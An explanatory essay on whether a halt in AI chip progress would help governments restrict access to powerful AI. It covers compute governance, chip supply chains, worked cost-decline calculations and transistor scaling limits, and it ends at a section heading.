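# Whether hardware progress could stop and make advanced AI controllable

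## What does progress in AI hardware mean, and why does it matter for control?

AI hardware is the physical equipment that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence, mainly specialised computer chips that work by the thousand in data centres. These chips have improved for decades. Each generation does more calculation per dollar and per unit of electricity, so building the same AI system takes fewer chips than it did a few years earlier.

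Better chips make powerful AI harder to restrict. Governments can count chips, monitor the buildings that hold them and block their sale, but they can do little of this with the other ingredients of AI. As chips improve, a dangerous system needs fewer of them, so more people can afford enough of them and they are easier to hide. The questions are therefore whether physics, cost or deliberate policy could stop chips from improving, and whether that would make it workable to restrict who can build and run powerful AI. "Control" here means restricting access to the technology, not steering the behaviour of an AI system once it exists.

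### Chips, fabs and the two uses of compute

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, tiny on-off switches wired together to do arithmetic. The processor in an ordinary laptop handles all sorts of instructions and runs them quickly one after another. An AI chip gives up some of that flexibility to do very many multiplications at once, which is most of what a neural network (the kind of program behind nearly all current AI) requires. The best-known AI chips descend from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which manufacturers first developed to draw images on screens. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites a Georgetown University estimate that the same work can cost tens to thousands of times as much on older or general-purpose chips.

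Factories called fabs make the chips, and a leading one costs more than $10 billion. Machines use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon, a step called lithography, and finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area. The industry calls each generation of this technique a process node and names it by a size in nanometres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the size once referred to the smallest features on a chip but no longer does, so a "2 nm" chip need not have any feature that measures two nanometres. The newest node is 2 nm, and according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026.

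AI developers use computing power, or compute, to train models and to run them. During training, chips process vast amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

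Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while one copy of the trained model can perhaps run on a few dozen, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. But millions of people use those copies, so inference (running the trained model) takes more compute in total than training. Amazon's cloud division once put inference at 90% of its workload. The difference matters a good deal for control because a training run is one enormous job, while inference is many small ones.

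### Four things that can improve separately

Hardware progress can mean an increase in any of four quantities. Transistor density is the number of transistors in a given area of chip. It drives Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per unit of electricity. Price-performance is the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. The compute stock is the total computing power of all existing AI chips, which depends on both how many there are and how powerful they are.

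Density, efficiency and price-performance have tended to rise together, since smaller transistors usually need less energy and for a long time also cost less apiece. But one can improve without the others. A chip does more operations per second, with no extra transistors, if it works with shorter numbers. Peak speed usually rises in inverse proportion to the length of the number format, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit. If Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, halved its prices, price-performance would double without any change to the chips. Density could also keep rising while price-performance stalled, because the cost of new fabs cancelled out the gain. So the idea of a "hardware plateau", meaning a lasting halt or near halt in the improvement of chips, is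 incomplete until one specifies which measure has stopped improving.

The stock of chips can keep growing during any of these plateaus. If a country owns one million of Nvidia's H100 chips and fabs deliver a million more of the same type over the next year, its stock doubles even though density, energy efficiency and price-performance stay the same. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 700 watts and, for late 2022, about $25,000, so the second million would cost about $25 billion and draw 0.7 gigawatts, or roughly twice that much power with the overheads of servers and buildings.

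Suppose instead that the country had replaced its first million chips with newer ones that were twice as fast and used the same power. Its total computing power would again have doubled, but without new buildings or extra electricity, so satellite images would not have shown the change.

The actual stock of AI chips grows both because chips get faster and because more are made. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, multiplying the number of chips of each type by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3. By the end of 2025, the world's cumulative chip sales had reached roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Price-performance grew far more slowly, doubling every two to two and a half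 years in the studies that Sastry and colleagues cite.

Broadcom's shipments of the chips it supplies to Google show how the two kinds of growth combine. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of chips shipped rose by about 65%, and Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power doubled. The average chip therefore became about a fifth more powerful, and the rest of the growth came from shipping more chips. These figures are rough, because most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two, and the figures rely on speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach. Still, if chip designs stopped improving, the stock of computing power would keep growing as long as fabs made chips faster than old ones went out of service.

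### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms and data

Besides compute, an AI system requires data, algorithms (the methods and program code) and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information. Once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Researchers call this the copy problem. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A finished model is also a file that can be copied. If its developer publishes the parameters, which makes it an open-weight model, or if a thief takes them, no one can recall the copies. A chip, by contrast, is in one place, and while one person uses its full capacity, nobody else can use it.

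Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable, and rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on each.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
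| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These marks are the judgements of nineteen researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, not measurements. The reasons for compute's top marks are concrete enough to check.

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking, and the biggest sites are now much larger. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI, a private group with no powers of inspection, tracks these sites through satellite images and building permits. Size alone doesn't identify an AI site, because most large data centres hold ordinary computers, and even at a confirmed AI site an outside observer can't see which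 models the chips are training. An owner could also hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, although in 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

A resource is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. To use an AI chip, a person has to own it or rent it, usually over the internet from a cloud company, and whoever holds the chip can refuse access or, as a last resort, unplug it. Exclusion works much better for training than for inference, because someone with a stolen model and a few dozen chips is hard to find and even harder to cut off. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI models would not be enough to address the worst risks, and that governments also need some control over development.

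Chips are quantifiable because one can count them and because their speed, memory and connections are known. A little arithmetic then gives the size of the training run that a given cluster could complete. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If 20,000 of them run for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, the total is

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

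or some 200 times the figure for GPT-3. A single H100 would need nearly 5,000 years for the same job, which is why nobody trains a leading model in a garage. No comparable sum exists for talent, where the best one can do is count things like citations. The sum has a weakness too, since total FLOP is only a stand-in for what a model can do. And it makes plain what better hardware does to control: with chips ten times as fast, 2,000 would finish the same run in the same 90 days.

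### A supply chain with few suppliers

The fourth property, concentration, makes the others easier to exploit, because a government that wants to know where the chips are going has few companies to ask. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). These firms design their chips but hire contract manufacturers to make them. In the third quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC held 75% of the contract manufacturing market, compared with 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*. Those figures cover both old and new process nodes. TSMC's share has been even higher at the newer ones, with about 90% of the contract market at 10 nm and below in 2020.

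TSMC in turn depends on EUV lithography machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light and are needed to make the most advanced chips efficiently. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and feeds it data, and which three companies supply. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share at 50%, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18% in the second quarter of 2026. The buyers are also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

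Some of these market positions change quickly. SK Hynix had 64% of the high-bandwidth memory market a year earlier, and Intel and Samsung, like TSMC, now have products at the newest node, 2 nm. So far these shifts have mostly been among companies in the United States and countries friendly to it, which is why BlueDot Impact could argue in 2023 that a coalition of a few actors could set safety conditions on the import of AI chips.

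### What better chips do to these properties

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues of the longer paper, warns that detectability and excludability weaken as chips and algorithms improve, because any given ability takes less money and less power to achieve. How much this matters depends on which systems are dangerous. If the danger comes from the most capable systems of the day, better chips change rather little, because as long as more compute produces more ability, the leaders will be the few who own the largest data centres, and those stay visible. If it comes from any system above a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help an amateur make a biological weapon, every year of progress puts that ability within reach of more people.

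A hardware plateau would mainly affect control over AI at a fixed level of ability. It would help only if price-performance and energy efficiency stopped improving, since those determine how much a given training run costs and how conspicuous it is. A halt in transistor density would matter only to the extent that it stopped those improvements. Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, could still continue on existing chips.

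## How would a halt in hardware progress help to keep AI under control?

Governments can find a large data centre far more easily than a small one, so the case for a halt rests on keeping the facility needed to train a dangerous system large. Better chips and better algorithms both shrink that facility, first to an ordinary industrial building, then to a room, and eventually to equipment that a university department could own. If chips stopped improving, the facility would stay large for longer, though how much longer would depend mostly on how fast algorithms improved.

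### Why small facilities defeat agreements

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group for which he has also written. In the scenario, the United States and China move their AI chips into data centres that both countries can inspect. The deal is "trustless", meaning that it should hold even if each side expects the other to cheat. The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records show where most of the rest are. Alexander expects this to work only until university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. After that, he writes, "trustless deals become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers".

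The 1.5% of hardware that inspectors would miss comes to 300,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. That is fifteen times the 20,000-chip cluster that could complete a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. So the deal protects only against systems that take far more compute than such a run, and every improvement in algorithms lets the hidden chips achieve more with the same compute. New chip designs help a cheat who smuggles chips, since a thousand chips of a later generation may do the work of several thousand old ones, but they don't improve chips that are already hidden.

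Alexander thinks governments could slow chips and algorithms a little with few downsides, but that a complete stop might take measures that look authoritarian, or a general slowdown of the economy. He doesn't conclude that governments should stop chip progress, and would rather the two countries get what they want from the deal within a few decades, before the required hardware becomes too small to find. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that control through compute would probably be infeasible if the hardware needed to train a catastrophically dangerous model shrank to a single consumer graphics card.

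### How many years a halt would buy

A short formula shows how quickly a fixed capability gets cheap. Let h be the factor by which hardware progress multiplies the operations a dollar buys each year, and let a be the factor by which algorithmic progress divides the operations the job requires. After one year the same training run costs 1/(h × a) of its old price, after two years 1/(h × a)², and so on. The number of years until it costs 1/R of today's price is therefore

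years = ln R / (ln h + ln a),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms turn the two multiplied gains into a sum, so hardware and algorithms each contribute their own term. Freezing either one means setting its factor to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Suppose that training a dangerous system costs $100 million today, and that the system can no longer be controlled once the cost falls to $100,000, which a small research group or a wealthy hobbyist could afford. The cost would then have to fall by a factor of 1,000. Suppose also that the yearly gains are, in round figures, h = 1.4, which means that price-performance doubles about every two years, and a = 3.

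| Assumption | h | a | Years until the run costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1.4 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Hardware frozen | 1 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Algorithms frozen | 1.4 | 1 | 20.5 |
| Both frozen | 1 | 1 | Never |

A complete and immediate halt in chip progress would lengthen the wait by about a year and a half. Freezing the algorithms instead would lengthen it by nearly sixteen years, because they account for three quarters of the combined rate of progress. A hardware halt lengthens the wait by the fraction ln h / ln a, which is 31% at these rates, whatever the run costs today. The wait is longer for a more expensive run. For one that costs $10 billion today, it is 8.0 years with progress in both and 10.5 years with hardware frozen.

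A late halt gains even less time. If chips keep improving for three more years and then stop, the cost of the $100 million run falls to $100,000 after 5.4 years, about seven months later than it would without a halt.

The assumed rates are roughly in line with past experience. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year. The example in the table assumes a 4.2-fold fall each year.

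*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) uses similar rates, with price-performance doubling every 2.1 years and the compute needed for a given ability halving every 8.4 months. Under the formula, the cost of a given ability would fall a thousandfold in 5.2 years at those rates, or in 7.0 years with hardware frozen. Scharre started from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and estimated that its final training run cost $50 million in 2022. Matching it in 2024 would cost $4 million with progress in both hardware and algorithms, and $7 million with better algorithms alone. By 2026 the figures would be about $250,000 and a little under $1 million.

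The result depends heavily on a. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the thousandfold fall takes 1.6 years with chip progress and 1.7 without it, so the halt adds about seven weeks. If a were only 1.5, the halt would lengthen the wait from 9.3 years to 17. Stopping chip progress therefore helps less the faster algorithms improve.

The formula also treats the two rates as independent, which they may not be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to try out new algorithms. Scharre also allows that an end to hardware gains might speed up algorithmic progress, because researchers might put more effort into it. A plateau in chip design wouldn't cut researchers off from compute, though, since the stock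 of chips would keep growing.

Price is only a proxy for how easily someone can find a training run, because inspectors look for chips, buildings and electricity. At a = 3, after 6.3 years with chip designs frozen, a run that needs 20,000 H100s and 25 megawatts today could be done in the same time with 20 H100s and 25 kilowatts, which would fit in a basement.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

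Cheaper training has two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money reaches a higher level each year. They write performance as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where i is the investment in dollars. Hardware price-performance (fₕ) determines how many operations the investment buys, and algorithmic efficiency (fₐ) determines how much performance those operations yield. On a graph of performance against investment, progress in hardware or algorithms shifts the whole curve. The access effect is the horizontal shift, and the performance effect is the vertical shift.

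Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers whose budgets stay constant: a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a developer with a moderate budget, and an individual. As efficiency improves, the leading company is the first to train a model with some new capability. Later the second developer can afford to train one, and later still the individual can, but by then the leading company is well ahead. Dangerous capabilities would mostly spread the same way, appearing first in a few large firms that a government can supervise and later reaching people it can't. Society has the time in between to prepare.

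In reality, spending on a frontier training run (one for a model at the leading edge) has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At that rate, it rises more than fortyfold in three years, while in the worked example the price of matching the frontier model of three years earlier falls more than seventyfold.

A plateau slows both effects, but it slows the access effect more. At the example's rates, hardware accounts for 23% of the speed at which a fixed capability gets cheaper, so without hardware gains the access effect slows by about a quarter. The leaders' progress also comes from a third source, their rising budgets. If those keep growing 3.5-fold a year, losing the hardware gains slows the leaders by only about an eighth.

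AI developers can't keep raising spending at the current pace indefinitely, and once their budgets level off, a halt in chip progress would slow them more. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calculates the energy a developer must supply by dividing the compute a model requires by the efficiency of the equipment. Extra compute brings diminishing returns. With Lu's illustrative exponent, reducing the avoidable part of a model's prediction error by a tenth takes about five times as much compute, and therefore five times as much energy if efficiency doesn't improve. By Lu's formula, a developer with a constant yearly energy budget would accumulate about 90 times its initial compute over ten years if efficiency doubled every two years, compared with 11 times if efficiency stood still.

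Lu's definition of efficiency includes software, number formats and model design as well as the chip, so a plateau in chip hardware would remove only part of the gain. Scharre projects what would happen if hardware improvement slowed from 2027 and ended by 2035, with spending growth slowing too. Leading developers would still reach 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2036, at $30 billion a run. Counting better algorithms, Scharre estimates that this would be equivalent to 10 billion times GPT-4's compute.

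A plateau would barely change the relative gap in compute between rich and poor developers. If everyone buys the same chips at the same prices, a firm with a thousand times the budget gets a thousand times the compute, whether or not the chips are improving. But each budget would buy less compute than it would if chips kept improving.

### Does safety depend on a fixed level or on a lead?

Some dangers can be contained if defenders have better models than attackers. For example, a large developer can use its best model to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. This defence works as long as the developer stays far enough ahead, even while everyone's models improve, so slower chip progress adds little to it.

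Other dangers arise once a model reaches a certain level of ability, even if the leading models are far ahead of it. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A lead also doesn't help much against a system that nobody can control. The leading company might recognise the danger and decline to deploy the system, but others would continue to gain the means to build it through the access effect, until one of them was less careful. For the same reason, Pilz and colleagues expect a pause among leading developers to get harder to sustain the longer it lasts.

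In an intermediate case, a lead helps for a while and then stops producing useful advantages. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that more compute gave the leaders almost no improvement while everyone else caught up. If some dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, the defenders' advantage in quality shrinks over time, although they could still run many more copies of their models. But where only relative strength counts, as in high-speed trading, even a slim lead may be enough.

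A hardware halt is most useful against biological weapons and uncontrollable systems. Laws usually use a fixed number of computing operations as a proxy for a fixed level of ability. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected a median of about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

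A plateau would only modestly reduce the number of models above the compute threshold, because most of the growth in compute comes from investment. Epoch AI assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year, with investment growing about threefold. Even in its pessimistic scenario, in which investment stalls after the data centres already under construction are built, 61 models would exceed the threshold by 2030. Better algorithms also let smaller runs reach the same ability, so the danger from models below the threshold grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors therefore have to monitor a growing share of the world's compute, or a very large share from the start.

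### What has to be true for a halt to help

Sastry and colleagues list three circumstances that make control through compute effective: a given ability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. A halt in chip progress keeps compute expensive. It doesn't keep the required amount high, and it doesn't stop people from splitting a run across several small sites. For a halt to keep a dangerous system out of reach, more has to hold:

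1. Price-performance and energy efficiency stop improving while the system still needs a large cluster.
2. Algorithmic progress slows as well, either because it depends on better hardware or because governments restrict the research. Barnett thinks some restriction on research would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months.
3. The system needs a great deal of compute to begin with. Some specialised models don't. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, and the 2023 executive order set its threshold for models trained on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one.
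4. Chips outside monitored data centres, including those in home computers, are too few or too poorly connected to do the training.
5. Nobody publishes or steals a finished dangerous model, which would need far fewer chips to run than to train. The parameters of the largest open-weight models fill about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett doubts that a government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.
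6. Chip production stays in a few hands. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold, but only while a small number of fabs make nearly all of them.
7. Governments monitor the large clusters and let each other check. A plateau restricts nobody by itself. It gives officials more time, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls in general may determine when a capability spreads more than whether it does. The year and a half in the worked example would be useful if, for instance, companies that synthesise DNA spent it learning to screen their orders for dangerous sequences.

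## How close are chips to their physical limits?

Transistors that lie side by side on silicon are almost as small as they can get. The Belgian research institute imec expects the distance between neighbouring transistors to nearly stop shrinking around 2030, after which chipmakers will have to stack them. Energy efficiency could still improve, perhaps by a factor of a few hundred in today's kind of chip. Price-performance has no physical limit of its own, and for AI chips it has risen faster since 2023 than the older studies found. The end of shrinking matters for control over AI only to the extent that it slows gains in efficiency and price-performance.

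### The slowdown in ordinary chips

Until the early 2000s, a smaller transistor was better in nearly every way. When engineers halved its length and width, they could also halve its voltage and current, so it used a quarter of the power on a quarter of the area. A chip could then hold four times as many transistors, and run them faster, without getting hotter. Engineers call this pattern Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It broke down in the mid-2000s, when voltages stopped falling in proportion to transistor size.

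A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls the current through a channel. Below a threshold voltage the switch counts as off, but some current still leaks through. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 0.06 volts can increase this leakage up to tenfold, so designers couldn't keep lowering it. As a result, power per square millimetre rises as transistors shrink, and the heat limits how fast the chip can run (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025, *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*). Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*.

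Designers kept adding transistors to chips, but more slowly than Moore's law predicts. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plots the average number of transistors on ordinary processors for each year from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The counts are per chip, not per square millimetre, and exclude AI chips.

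On-chip memory has shrunk less than logic. Its cells, called SRAM, hold the numbers that a processor is about to use. IBM shrank them by 40% in a 2026 prototype, which IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* described as a leap that the industry hadn't seen in over a decade. This implies that the process nodes in between shrank SRAM rather little.

Energy efficiency slowed too. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite studies in which the operations a computer performs per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, and every 2.7 years after that. (CMOS is the technology of practically all current chips.)

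### Why AI chips did better

AI chips have shown little of this slowdown so far. Epoch AI calculates that the amount of AI chip performance that the average dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI measures performance as a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long scores no higher.

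Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years with only one big change of generation are weak evidence for a trend, but a longer comparison supports it. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. A complete halt in hardware progress would gain 1.7 years at 49% annual growth, instead of the 1.5 years at 40% in the earlier worked example.

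Estimates of energy efficiency gains are less consistent. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a gain of roughly 40% a year and a doubling time of about 2.7 years, but that doubling time implies a gain of only 29% a year. In the overview's example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. A range of 30% to 40% a year seems safe.

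*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 102 of Nvidia's data-centre chips and fits growth rates to the fastest chip of each year from 2007 to 2025.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 68.7% |
| 16-bit operations per second per watt | 55.4% |
| Memory size | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 29.6% |
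| Launch price | 22.7% |
| Power | 8.6% |

Smaller transistors account for only part of the first row. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. The first tensor cores performed 64 multiplications and additions in one clock cycle. Together these changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Nvidia also raised the chips' power use from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the B300 in 2025, and made the chips bigger until they approached the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Since Blackwell, each "chip" has been two pieces of silicon with a fast link between them.

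Several of these gains can't go on for long:

- **Shorter numbers.** Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with speed roughly doubling at each halving, and Epoch AI sees little or no room below that. Even if one-bit arithmetic worked for everything, only two halvings would remain.
- **Specialised circuits.** Ho and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare multiplier needs. Better design could recover some of that factor of ten, but the chip also needs control circuits.
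- **Dropping other uses.** Scientific computing needs 64-bit numbers. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has fallen since 2022, as AI took priority, and designers can give that space away only once.
- **Larger packages.** Two pieces of silicon do twice the work of one, but they also cost about twice as much to make and use about twice the power. The number of operations per chip rises, and price-performance and energy efficiency hardly change.

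Memory and the links between chips have more room to improve than peak computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by peak speed grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also includes memory and communication between chips, which peak speed leaves out. Chips could therefore keep getting better at inference after their operations per second plateau.

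### What stops transistors from shrinking

A transistor with a very short channel is hard to switch off because the gate has less control over the current and electrons start to tunnel, crossing a barrier without the energy normally needed to do so. The chance of tunnelling rises steeply as the barrier gets thinner. In 2023, Constantin cited an estimate that heat alone makes silicon gates unreliable below 4 or 5 nanometres, and expected the industry to reach that length by 2030. Other materials would allow shorter gates.

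Transistors leak some current even when they are switched off, and across a whole chip this can use a lot of power. Ho and colleagues use a leakage current of 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor, at 0.65 volts. For the 80 billion transistors of an H100, that comes to 520 watts, or three quarters of the chip's rated power. Real chips leak far less. A 2014 measurement put leakage below 2% of power use, although forecasters in the early 2000s had expected it to dominate by the end of that decade. Leakage is low partly because engineers changed the transistor's shape. They first wrapped the gate around three sides of the channel, and in the newest chips they wrap it around all four. Because the gate now surrounds the channel, further gains have to come from thinner channels or other materials.

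Wires are a worse problem than switches. Every time a signal changes, the chip charges or discharges a wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Thinning a wire barely changes the charge each millimetre holds at a given voltage, but it raises the wire's resistance, which slows signals. A better insulator between the wires would help by at most a factor of four over ordinary silicon dioxide. By 2004, wires already used about half of the energy needed to switch signals, and a modern chip contains kilometres of them.

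Moving data takes even more energy once it leaves the chip. In Ho and colleagues' figures, one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as multiplying it, so AI chips are designed to use each number many times per fetch. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI+HW 2035* that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it.

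Memory speed is also a limit. At the growth rates in the table, a chip has to do fourteen times as many operations per byte fetched as one from ten years earlier, or sit idle. Constantin calculated in 2023 that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 if memory kept improving at its old pace and developers let data transfer take at most twice as long. That scenario has not come about, since the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Constantin had also listed ways around the limit, such as stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often.

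Printing also limits how small chip features can be. ASML's current EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can resolve features of 13 nanometres. Its newer "High NA" machines gather light from a wider range of angles and can resolve features of 8 nanometres. A further step, still only planned, would reach about 6 nanometres if resolution scales the same way.

### What the industry plans to do about it

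imec works with most of the large chipmakers, and its roadmap is the closest thing the industry has to a common plan. The May 2026 edition runs from today's 2 nm node to a node called A2, for "2 angstroms" or 0.2 nanometres, around 2041. The names are only labels, but two other numbers describe real dimensions, as Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains: the spacing between transistor gates, and the height of a standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers assemble circuits. Multiplying the two gives a rough area per cell, and from that the density. The dates and sizes for the middle rows below are from TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

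| Node | Planned year | Gate spacing | Cell height | Density relative to 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nm") | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

If everything goes to plan, density rises a little more than threefold in twelve years, or about 10% a year, compared with the 64-fold increase Moore's law would have given. Gate spacing hardly changes after 2030, and nearly all of the gain comes from shorter cells.

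The main way to fit more transistors into each square millimetre of a chip package is to stack them. A logic circuit uses two complementary kinds of transistor, which today sit next to each other. In a complementary FET (CFET), one sits on top of the other. imec tentatively plans this change for the A7 node in the early 2030s, although TrendForce notes that adoption at that node is uncertain. imec also wants to build the processor as several layers of circuits, each made with the process that suits it. Manufacturers would still have to make every layer, and heat from the lower layers would have to escape past the upper ones.

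The roadmap's most promising targets for AI may be those for memory. Between the A14 and A2 nodes, imec aims for a 200-fold increase in bandwidth per square millimetre for the fast memory next to the processor. Always Be Curious estimates that placing this memory so close to the processor would cut the energy per bit tenfold.

Chipmakers have already begun to deliver power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Intel accepted its first commercial High NA lithography machine in December 2025. Stacked transistors are at a much earlier stage. TSMC has shown a test circuit with about 1,000 of them, whereas Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion ordinary transistors.

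In June 2026 IBM (2026) announced "the world's first sub-1 nanometer (nm) chip technology", with nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, about twice the density of its 2 nm chip of 2021. The technology stacks two layers by bonding two wafers together, which lets IBM choose a different material for each layer. The reported experiments confirm only that the bonding works, that the two layers can have different channels, and that an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, switches as expected. IBM projects 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency, and expects production in five years at the earliest.

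Outside analysts view the design favourably, with reservations. TechInsights' *IBM’s NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* credits it with "obvious electrical and manufacturing advantages" over other stacked transistors. Jon Peddie Research considers manufacturability the central question, because the two wafers must line up almost perfectly and the connections between layers must be reliable. Even if the design works, its 70% gain in energy efficiency is about what AI chips have lately achieved every year and a half to two years, so new transistors alone won't sustain the recent pace.

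Channels only a few atoms thick come last on imec's plan, around 2041. The gate controls all of the current in a sheet that thin, so the channel can be shorter before it leaks. Constantin mentions a single laboratory device from Tsinghua University, a transistor made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide with a claimed size of 0.34 nanometres. Dates this far out are uncertain. A slower schedule reported by the news site Wccftech puts the first stacked transistors in 2034 and the A3 node in 2040, two years later than imec.

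### The thermodynamic floor

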